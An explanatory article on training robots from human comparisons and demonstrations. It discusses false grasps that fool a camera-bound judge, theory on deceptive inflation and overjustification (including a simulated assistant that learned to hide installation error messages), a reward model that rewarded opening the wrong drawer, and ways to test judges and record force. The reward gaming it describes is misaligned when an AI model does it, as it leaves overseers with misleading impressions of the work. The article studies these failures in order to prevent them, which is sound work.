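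| Outcome | Before training | False grasp earns 1 | False grasp earns 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True grasp | 1% | 8% | 33% |
| False grasp | 10% | 79% | 13% |
| Other failure | 89% | 13% | 54% |

True grasps become more common in both cases. With the misled judge, the success rate rises eightfold, so someone who measured only that rate might conclude that training was going well, even though the robot now fakes a grasp in about four out of five attempts.

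With the misled judge, the robot makes ten false grasps for every true one before and after training, because true and false grasps earn the same reward. Training harder, with β at 0.1, almost eliminates visible failures but doesn't improve that ratio. True grasps reach only 9 percent and false ones 91 percent. With the better view, the same change in β raises true grasps to 99 percent.

False grasps still rise slightly with the better view, from 10 to 13 percent. Their reward of 0.2 is low, but the average attempt at the start earns only 0.03. When the penalty is strong enough that training changes the policy only a little, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the average for all attempts. A bad outcome can therefore become more common even when the judge correctly ranks it below success, as long as most other attempts score worse.

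The formula applies only roughly to the 2017 hand. Christiano and colleagues' method limited how much each update could change the policy, but not the total change from the starting policy. Real training can also produce behaviour the starting policy never showed, which the formula does not allow for.

### Looking good to the observer

Lang and colleagues developed a general theory of judges who see only part of a situation, and they mention the misread robot hand as an earlier example. They distinguish a performance's true value, G, from its apparent value, G_obs, which is the value the judge expects after seeing the recording. If the judge makes enough comparisons, the standard method learns G_obs, so training favours the policy that looks best to the judge, whatever its true value.

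The judge can be wrong in two directions:

overestimation = G_obs − G, or 0 if that is negative

underestimation = G − G_obs, or 0 if that is negative

Lang and colleagues average each error over everything a policy does, and compare the trained policy with the one that has the highest true value. The trained policy shows *deceptive inflation* if the judge overestimates it more than it overestimates the best one, and it also looks better to the judge. It shows *overjustification* if the judge underestimates it less than it underestimates the best one, but its true value is lower, so the robot gives up some real value to make its good work visible.

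Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, illustrated both behaviors with his childhood chores in an interview with the podcast host Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation, because it makes the house look cleaner than it is. Carrying a broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents can see him working is overjustification. It wastes time and blocks their view of the television.

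For the grasping hand, imagine three policies. The first puts the hand in front of the ball without touching it. The second grasps the ball normally and visibly drops it in one attempt in ten. The third also grasps the ball, but then turns it towards the camera to show the grip, which takes time and causes more drops. The values in the table are invented, on a scale where a successful normal grasp is worth 1. The trusting judge accepts every apparent grasp as real, while the sceptical judge gives an apparent grasp a 50 percent chance of being real unless the robot shows the grip.

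| Policy | True value | Looks to a trusting judge | Looks to a sceptical judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand in front of the ball | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Normal grasp | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Grasp, then show the grip | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Training favours the empty hand when the judge is trusting (deceptive inflation) and showing the grip when the judge is sceptical (overjustification). Neither judge teaches the robot the normal grasp, even though that grasp has the highest true value.

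Overjustification is the milder problem, since the robot still picks up the ball. Emmons agreed with Filan that it can be seen as a loss people accept in order to be cautious.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. If a normal grasp never failed, a trusting judge would rate it as highly as the empty hand, so the truly best policy would also look best and the theorem would not apply. With equal rewards, the robot might learn whichever it happened to do more often at the start, as in the earlier example.

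The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The same events always produce the same recording.
- The judge makes unlimited comparisons, and training finds the policy that scores highest.
- The judge works out the expected value of each clip and chooses between clips according to the Bradley–Terry formula.
- The judge's beliefs depend on the recording and do not take account of which policy produced it.
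- The robot can observe everything that matters, including what the judge can't see.

Real people do not calculate expected values so neatly. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice. They also tested the theory, but only in small simulations with an artificial judge. In one, a software assistant learned to hide the error messages from a failed installation when the judge was not suspicious enough of a log without errors. The assistant's behaviour changed at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

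Deceptive inflation, like the false grasp of 2017, requires no intention to deceive. Emmons told Filan that the team had deliberately defined it without reference to what the machine knows or thinks.

A judge who knew exactly how the robot behaved and reasoned perfectly would be right on average. In the worked example, only one apparent grasp in eleven is real at the start, so this judge would value each at about 0.09. With β at 0.25, false grasps would rise only from 10 to 14 percent, but true grasps would also rise only from 1 to 1.4 percent, because a judge who distrusts all apparent grasps equally gives the robot little reason to attempt a real one.

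### When it helps to model the judge's view

If the system has an accurate model of what a judge will believe after seeing each recording, it can sometimes infer what the judge really values. In Emmons's example, a broken screen swaps red and blue. The standard method would conclude that a judge who prefers red prefers blue, but a system that accounted for the swap would correctly infer that the judge prefers red.

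The same reasoning can work when the judge is merely unsure. Let a be the value of a real grasp and b the value of a false one, both compared with a hand that is plainly empty. Suppose judges believe an apparent grasp is real with 90 percent probability when they see it from one camera, and with 30 percent probability from another. If their comparisons show that they value it at 0.9 from one camera and 0.3 from the other, then

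0.9a + 0.1b = 0.9

0.3a + 0.7b = 0.3

The only solution is a = 1 and b = 0, so the system has learned that a false grasp is worthless, even though the judges could never be sure they were seeing one.

The first camera alone gives one equation for two unknowns. The correct values fit it, but so do a = 0 and b = 9, which would reward only false grasps. Lang and colleagues found that more feedback of the same kind cannot remove this ambiguity. A second camera cannot remove it either if it doesn't change the judges' beliefs.

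Lang and colleagues tried the approach in four simulated cases where the standard method had failed. It found the best policy in three, although they attribute one of these successes to luck because the theory had predicted some ambiguity. They also found that with such ambiguity, a system that models the judge's beliefs can settle on values that make it behave worse than it would under the standard method.

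The main practical difficulty is knowing the judges' beliefs, which differ from person to person. Few judges could say how likely they think it is that a hand is holding a ball. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, but this helps little if the assumptions are badly wrong. The robot must also be able to tell real grasps from false ones itself, for instance from its joint readings, or it can't act on what the system has learned.

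### A reward model that confused two drawers

The experiments by Luo and colleagues show how training can amplify a judge's mistake. The judge was Robometer, a reward model that takes an instruction and eight frames of a robot's attempt and estimates the probability that the robot succeeded. The robot was told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open.

After learning from demonstrations, the robot's policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2 percent of simulated attempts. In another 14.1 percent, it failed but pulled the upper drawer further open. The researchers then trained it on 5,040 more attempts, using Robometer's estimate as the reward. In separate runs, they instead used a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, or the simulator's reading of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

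| Source of the reward | Middle drawer opened | Wrong drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator reading | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Successes and wrong-drawer openings both increased in all five training runs with Robometer. The runs with the simulator reading used the same task, starting policy and training method, so the difference between the two sets of runs must come from the reward.

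The policies behaved similarly on a physical robot arm, without any further training. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 percent of 120 trials, compared with 24.2 percent after training with Robometer and 10.0 percent after training with the simulator reading. The estimated difference between the two trained groups is 14.2 percentage points, but with so few trials it could plausibly be from 4 to 25. The success rate also rose on the physical robot, from 10.8 percent to 17.5 percent with Robometer and to 20.0 percent with the simulator reading.

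### Why the accuracy checks missed it

Before training, Robometer looked accurate. If someone had picked one successful attempt and one failed attempt at random, Robometer would have scored the success higher 85 percent of the time. But most of the failures were easy to recognise because the robot had achieved very little. Of the 424 failed attempts by the starting policy, 352 were of this kind and only 72 were wrong-drawer openings. Robometer scored successes above the easy failures 91.4 percent of the time, but above the wrong-drawer openings only 53.9 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure is the weighted average:

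(352/424) × 91.4% + (72/424) × 53.9% = 85%

The robot also succeeded more often as training went on, which is another common check. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer openings 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts. Because both scored well above average, training made both more common and the easy failures less common.

The formula from the grasping example roughly reproduces this. Robometer's averages imply a score of about 0.18 for the easy failures. With β set to 0.5, a value chosen here to fit the results, the formula gives 30 percent successes, 23 percent wrong-drawer openings and 47 percent other failures. The measured figures were 27, 25 and 48 percent.

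The success check can reveal the problem when training favours the highest scores more strongly. In a restricted version of the experiment, the policy could choose only among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, each leading to somewhat different movements. In one run, the robot went from opening the wrong drawer in 8 of 64 attempts to doing so in 54, while its successes fell from 12 to 4.

These experiments illustrate how training amplifies a mistake, but they are not evidence about human perception. The judge, Robometer, was a model, and its error was about which object the robot had moved. The frames showed which drawer was open, whereas in the false grasp the camera's position hid the gap between the hand and the object. Luo and colleagues suggest that people could label the drawer attempts by watching the videos. Even when the instruction named the upper drawer, Robometer gave higher scores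 to attempts that opened the middle one. It had evidently learned to recognise a drawer opening without connecting it to the drawer named in the instruction. Robometer also stayed fixed during training, whereas people comparing new clips as training went on would probably have noticed the wrong drawer and marked those attempts down.

### Predicting the problem and changing the picture

The formula needs only the starting policy's behaviour and its scores, so people can use it before training. Luo and colleagues recorded the starting policy's attempts, labelled those that used the wrong object, and compared their average score with the average for the attempts that wrong-object ones might replace. If the wrong-object attempts score higher, training will probably make them more common. The prediction was right in all nine of their simulated studies, and they had made seven of those predictions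 before training.

In the clearest test, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block, with a similar cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the wrong cube directly replaced stacking the right one. The researchers predicted that Robometer would encourage this mistake in only one of three arrangements of the cubes. In that arrangement, the share of attempts in which the robot stacked the wrong cube rose from 20 percent to 69 percent. In the other two, it fell to zero.

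This check requires someone or something that can recognise the bad outcome. A person can label a wrong drawer from the video, but would need another camera or an instrument reading to label a false grasp.

Luo and colleagues also corrected the reward without retraining Robometer. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object the instruction had not named to its starting position, re-rendered the frames and had Robometer score them. An attempt that had opened only the upper drawer then appeared to have achieved nothing. In simulation, training on these scores raised successes by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-drawer openings by only 1.9, almost the same as with the simulator reading. On the physical robot, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials.

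This fix changes what the judge sees, not the judge, as did the white lines that OpenAI added to its grasping scene. It requires a simulator, because nobody can close a drawer in a finished video of a real robot and film the attempt again.

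## Testing a judge and choosing between demonstrations and comparisons

Training a robot on people's judgments amplifies any errors in them, so it makes sense to test the judges first. The test needs a sensor or simulator that measures the property being judged, but only for a few hundred clips. The same steps work for testing a coach, an examiner or a reward model.

1. Name the property that makes the performance good. "Wipes the board well" is too vague, but a sensor can check "presses with 5 to 15 newtons along the whole strip".
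2. Ask whether the property changes the picture, either during the action or afterwards. A hand pressing an eraser on a whiteboard looks much like a hand hovering just above it, but only pressing removes the ink.
3. Film attempts while the instrument records the property. Include good attempts, obvious failures and failures that look like successes.
4. Show judges the clips without the readings, and count their correct answers separately for each property and each camera view.
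5. Have people perform the task, and use the same instrument to count how often they succeed.
6. Choose between demonstrations, comparisons and a reward taken directly from the instrument.

All the clips should show the same task. Otherwise, judges can guess the force from the kind of task, as the ergonomists may have done. Too many easy clips also inflate the score, as they did in one study of chest compressions.

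If judges do badly, a few more trials can show why. If a different camera view raises their accuracy, the original view lacked information. If a short lesson with examples helps, the judges probably lacked a standard to judge by. If neither helps but a model can sort the same clips correctly, the clips contain the information but people can't extract it.

### How many answers a test needs

Suppose judges see 100 pairs of clips, each with one good grip and one bad, and pick the good grip 60 times. Guessing would be right about 50 times. The 95 percent interval for their true accuracy is roughly

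p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of answers. Here that gives 0.60 ± 0.096, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50 to 70 percent. This is too close to chance to train on, because judges who see no difference at all could produce much the same result.

| Answers | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 50–70% |
| 400 | 240 | 55–65% |
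| 1,000 | 600 | 57–63% |
| 100 | 80 | 72–88% |

The formula assumes that the answers are independent. Ten judges who all see the same ten pairs also give 100 answers, but one misleading pair can produce ten wrong ones. Showing many different pairs is better than showing a few pairs to many people.

Even if a larger test showed that judges are right 60 percent of the time, that average could hide poor accuracy on the pairs that matter most, as it did with the reward model that confused two drawers. The judges might be right 90 percent of the time when one clip shows an obvious failure, but only 30 percent of the time when the bad clip looks like a success. The look-alike pairs therefore need their own score, and if that score is low, comparisons should be ruled out however high the average is.

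### Agreement between judges is not accuracy

Robotics researchers often check human ratings by measuring whether the raters agree. In *BOT-Scale* (2026), eight people rated 800 videos of robot tasks from 1 to 5, and the reliability of their average was 0.951, where 1 is perfect. A ninth rater would add almost nothing. But raters also agree when they share an illusion, such as the false grasp of 2017, and only an instrument reading can show whether they are right.

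Agreement also varies with the question. In *RealityBench* (2026), people judged whether images acceptably documented a piece of physical work. Their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.44 for one kind of image to 0.86 for another, so a single overall figure would have hidden the difficult cases.

The same problem arises when a team replaces human judges with a program and checks it against human ratings. *Shades of Success* (2026) describes a score based on how objects move relative to one another. Across 105 robot attempts, it correlated at 0.81 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.28 for a general model given the videos. It detected, for example, that a peg had missed its hole and pushed against the box before going in. People can see such faults, so their ratings are a reasonable check on this score, though they would be a poor check on a program that estimates grip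 force.

### Which method to choose

The two counts, of how often judges are right and how often performers succeed, point to a method.

| | Judges are usually right | Judges are near chance |
|---|---|---|
| People usually succeed | Demonstrations to start with, then comparisons to improve on them | Demonstrations, recorded with a sensor |
| People rarely succeed | Comparisons | A reward taken from the instrument |

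The backflip belongs in the lower left because anyone could recognise one but nobody could demonstrate it with Hopper's body. Gripping an egg in front of a single camera belongs in the upper right. Suppose people keep their grip within the safe range in 85 of 100 attempts but pick the safer of two filmed grips only 55 times in 100. A team can use the sensor to discard the 15 attempts outside that range and train on the rest, without asking anyone to judge the recordings.

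The two percentages are not on the same scale, because guessing is right 50 percent of the time when choosing between two clips, while gripping an egg has no comparable baseline. They can't measure the size of an inverted gap, but they are enough to choose a training method.

Demonstrations lose their advantage when the robot's body is too different from a person's, when the aim is to do better than people can, or when the recording leaves out the property that matters. For example, a robot learning from a video gets no more information about force than a judge watching the same video.

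If an instrument can measure every attempt, judges are often unnecessary for assessing a single property such as force. But many teams can afford sensors only for a test of a few hundred clips, not for every robot and every hour of training. Most tasks also have qualities that no sensor measures, such as whether a movement looks safe to someone standing nearby.

### Wiping a whiteboard with and without force

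A robot that learns only the visible part of a demonstration can miss the force involved. In *Learning Force-Reactive Humanoid Loco-Manipulation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) taught a humanoid robot to press an eraser against a whiteboard and wipe off a marked strip. People gave the demonstrations without the robot, holding in each hand a gripper with a camera and a force sensor. A policy that used the force data erased the strip in 8 of 10 trials. A policy without that data succeeded in 3 of 10 and usually hovered above the board.

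Both policies learned from the same demonstrations, received the same wrist-camera images and hand-position data, and moved the robot through the same controller. The less successful policy neither received force readings nor specified how hard the controller should press. Li and colleagues also tested policies that lacked only one of these two functions. The last column adds two other tasks, pushing a heavy wheeled frame and turning a box.

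| Policy receives force readings | Policy commands a force | Strips erased | Successes in all three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 8 of 10 | 24 of 30 |
| No | Yes | 7 of 10 | 20 of 30 |
| Yes | No | 4 of 10 | 11 of 30 |
| No | No | 3 of 10 | 8 of 30 |

Commanding a force mattered more than sensing one. The policy that could only sense force detected contact but couldn't press harder, while the one that could only command force sometimes kept wiping in the air when the board was further away. Even that second version of the robot still relied on force data, because its controller used the wrist sensor to adjust the pressure.

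With only ten trials each, a difference as large as 8 against 3 would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. The totals for the three tasks are much stronger evidence. The researchers had also moved the board 3 centimetres nearer or further than in the demonstrations, so that a robot copying the demonstrated path would press too hard or miss it. Copying positions might work better when the board stays where it was.

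People could not tell hovering from pressing in the wrist images, but they could easily see afterwards whether the strip was gone. Comparisons could have taught this robot to press hard enough if the clips ran to the end and showed the board. They would not have taught it to avoid pressing too hard, because that leaves the board just as clean.

### Demonstrations that record force

Recording the force is not enough if the robot then copies only the positions, because on a hard surface the recorded position of the fingertip is the same whether the person pushes gently or firmly. In *DexForce*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) had people guide the fingers of a robot hand by hand through six tasks, such as unscrewing a nut and opening an earphone case, while sensors at the base of the fingertips measured the force.

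The researchers corrected for this by giving the robot a target beyond the surface:

target position = recorded position + k × force

The finger can't reach the target, so it presses on the surface, and it presses harder the further away the target is. The researchers chose the constant k by trying values until the robot could repeat the demonstrations. The wiping robot used the same principle with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, so a command to press with 10 newtons put its target 5 centimetres behind the board's surface. The robot then shifted the target until the sensor showed the right force.

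Policies trained on these corrected targets succeeded in 76 percent of trials on average, with 30 trials for each task. Policies trained on the recorded positions almost never succeeded, although they also received the force readings and images. Most of them moved the fingers to the object and then applied no force. In the nut task, the position-trained policy unscrewed the nut in 23 of 30 trials by pushing on its corners, but it never gripped the nut to finish the task.

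Chen and colleagues then removed the force readings from the policy's input but kept the corrected targets. Success fell in all six tasks, including from 17 of 30 trials to 1 in the earphone task. A simple signal for whether each finger was touching something did not make up for the loss.

Like holding an egg, the tasks could be done with a range of forces, so a range of values for k worked. The method is slow, and one person can comfortably guide only two fingers. The person's hand also blocks the camera's view, so the robot has to repeat each demonstration alone to produce usable images. Chen and colleagues accept that the method may not suit large-scale data collection.

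The demonstrator's sense of touch may also matter. In *Feel the Force*, a robot trained on 30 demonstrations by a person wearing a touch-sensitive glove placed an egg in a pot in 13 of 15 trials. When the researchers trained it on 30 demonstrations by someone steering the robot remotely, it failed in all 15. Across five delicate tasks, the robot succeeded in 58 of 75 trials after training on the glove demonstrations and 21 of 75 after training on the remote ones. The remote operator had to judge the grip by sight, much as a judge watching a video does. But steering a robot remotely is also harder than using one's own hand, so touch may not account for the whole difference.

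Giving a policy touch only as an input does not reliably help. *VT-WAM* (2026) compares several policies on six tasks that involve contact. A policy with vision alone succeeded in 37 percent of trials, one with touch among its inputs in 33 percent, and one that also learned to predict how the touch sensor would deform in 82 percent. These policies differ in design as well as in their use of touch, but the pattern fits the wiping results.

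### What successful demonstrations leave out

Even good demonstrations with force readings are incomplete, because they mostly show what happens when everything goes well. In *ForceWAM*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a robot slide along the surface of a force scale while pressing with 5 to 15 newtons. Seven existing methods, several of which used force readings, were trained on 200 successful demonstrations and succeeded in only 10 to 20 percent of trials. The researchers' own method reached 40 percent with the same demonstrations.

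They then added 200 recordings of the robot pressing, sliding and letting go without a goal, and success rose to 85 percent. These recordings show how the force changes when the robot presses further or backs away, which a demonstration that stays near 10 newtons does not. Their method used the added recordings only to learn which movements produce which changes in force, and learned the goal from the demonstrations. When the researchers gave the same recordings to two methods that copy actions directly, both did worse, presumably because they also copied the aimless movements.

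Each policy had only 20 trials per task, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The scoring is still a good model for testing judges, because a viewer can see whether the robot reached the end of the path but needs the force reading to tell whether the force stayed between 5 and 15 newtons.

### Who decides which demonstrations were good

Demonstrations still require judgment, because somebody has to decide which ones are worth copying. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) notes that sorting them by hand is slow and error-prone, and that even experts may struggle to tell which are unreliable. A person might easily pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, but a robot that copies this grip tends to drop the spoon. Because the recorded attempt succeeded, nothing in the recording shows that it is a bad example.

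People who sort attempts from video judge them by what they can see. For *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers graded successful attempts from video, using signs such as hesitation, dropped objects and repeated tries. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 85 percent. *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026) describes a blind comparison of successful robot clips produced by two ways of collecting demonstrations. Viewers looked for reasonable, stable and repeatable movement, and preferred the new method's clips in about 70 percent of comparisons. A smooth clip may well be a good example for a task such as moving a cup, but if the task depends on force, viewers could prefer the smoother of two clips without knowing that the robot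 was squeezing too hard.

### When the picture is better than the joint readings

Robots often label their own attempts as successes or failures, and a wrong label puts a bad example into the training data. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) studied failures that a simulated two-armed robot had logged as successes. The robot's two tasks were to pass a cube from one arm to the other and to insert a peg into a socket. Bedi varied the position and friction of the objects so that some attempts went wrong, and took the true result of each attempt from the simulator.

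He then trained two programs to find the false successes. One used the speeds of the arm joints throughout the attempt. The other used only the object's position and apparent size in the final image.

| | Final image | Joint data |
|---|---|---|
| Failed insertions caught | 94% | 65% |
| Genuine insertions accepted | 99% | 81% |
| Failed transfers caught | 99% | 97% |
| Genuine transfers accepted | 99% | 98% |

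For insertion, the image was clearly the better evidence. This makes sense because a failed insertion leaves the peg in the wrong place, which a camera records well. A failed transfer changes the weight on the arm, which affects the joints too. Bedi also tried adding force data, which made no measurable difference.

The percentages for insertion come from about 48 failures in the test set, of which the image program detected 45 and the joint program 31. Bedi used a single random seed and a scripted controller that was given the peg's true position. The simulated sensors had no noise, and the joint program relied on speed differences of around one part in a thousand, which real sensors probably couldn't detect, so the joint program might do even worse on a real robot.

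However, the study may have understated how well joint data can reveal failures. The robot's own success check used joint data, and Bedi kept only the attempts that had passed it, so every failure in the study was one that a joint-based check had already missed. Both detectors were also programs, so the 94 percent does not measure how well people would judge the same images.

An instrument is useful only if it measures the property being judged. Force sensors are suited to judging a grip or how a board was wiped, but a plain photograph may be the best way to check whether a peg is in its hole.

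### Repairs and their costs

If the test shows that judges are near chance, a team may be able to repair the evidence instead of giving up on comparisons.

| Repair | What it can fix | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Another camera | A gap or position hidden from one view | More footage to record and watch, and still no force on a stiff surface |
| Drawn depth cues | Doubt about which object is nearer | Easy in a simulator, but a real scene needs physical marks or a carefully measured camera position |
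| Force readings shown to judges | Hidden force | A sensor for every attempt, and judges who know the right range |
| Splitting the reward | Judges rating qualities they can't see | A sensor, and a decision about how much each part counts |

The easiest fix is usually another camera for a real robot and drawn lines, such as OpenAI's white lines, for a simulated one. Neither helps much in judging force. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) compared adding touch sensors with adding a wrist camera to a robot that already had other cameras. The touch sensors led to more successes on all three tasks that depended heavily on contact, and the difference was statistically significant on two. The study covers one robot, one kind of touch sensor and one training run, and it tests policies rather than judges. Still, a judge watching the wrist camera would have the same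 images as the policy that used it, and would also lack touch.

If the video shows the force, for example as a number or a coloured bar, judges can read it instead of estimating it by eye. If the right force is always the same, a program can apply the limit more cheaply than a person. People are more useful when the right force depends on the situation, since a push that is fine on a table may hurt someone's elbow. The reward model needs the force readings too, or it will have to learn from verdicts based on information it doesn't have.

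Splitting the reward means using preferences for what the picture shows and a sensor for what it doesn't. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, did this for a robot arm that pulls a sleeve onto a person who is moving. A preference-trained reward model scored how far the sleeve had got, and the robot's force readings supplied a penalty:

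reward = visible progress − 0.1 × (force / 8)²

The penalty reaches its maximum of 0.1 at 8 newtons, and only 5 percent of the forces in the training data were higher than that. A pull of 4 newtons gets a penalty of 0.025, while pulls of 8 and 16 newtons both get 0.1, so the formula gives the robot no reason to prefer 8 newtons to 16. In the trials with people, a separate rule stopped the robot above 18 newtons. The total reward can range from −1 to 1, so a rough pull still scores higher than a gentle one if it looks more than 0.1 better in the picture.

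The preferences were generated by software rather than people. A model that interprets images and text supplied 4,000 of the labels by choosing the picture in which the jacket was further on. Another 4,000 labels marked the later of two pictures from the same attempt as better, which is wrong whenever the sleeve has snagged. In a small comparison with three participants, the robot covered 87 percent of the arm using both kinds of labels, compared with 84 percent using the model's labels alone and 77 percent using the time-based labels alone.

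Hao and colleagues then tested the robot on 12 people. In 168 trials, it covered 85 percent of the arm on average. The wearers generally agreed that the force was appropriate, and rated it as more appropriate than with two earlier methods. Their opinion is valuable because they could feel the force, which no viewer could. But none of the comparisons removed the force penalty alone, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from splitting the reward. The robot also relied on a single camera, so when people lowered their arm, the sleeve hid it from view and coverage fell to 60 percent.

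A team can also learn the reward from touch. *TaRL* (2026) trains a model on successful and failed demonstrations to estimate a task's progress from how a touch sensor deforms. Adding this reward raised a real robot's success at picking up a cube from 37 to 97 percent, and a simulated robot's success at threading a nut from 34 to 56 percent. Combining it with a reward based on images improved the results further. Learning from touch avoids asking a judge about contact, but every demonstration must be recorded with a touch sensor and correctly labeled as a success or failure.

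After any repair, the team has to test the judges again, then repeat the test during training with clips of the robot's latest attempts. A judge who can recognise every failure in the first set of clips may never have seen the failures the robot learns later.
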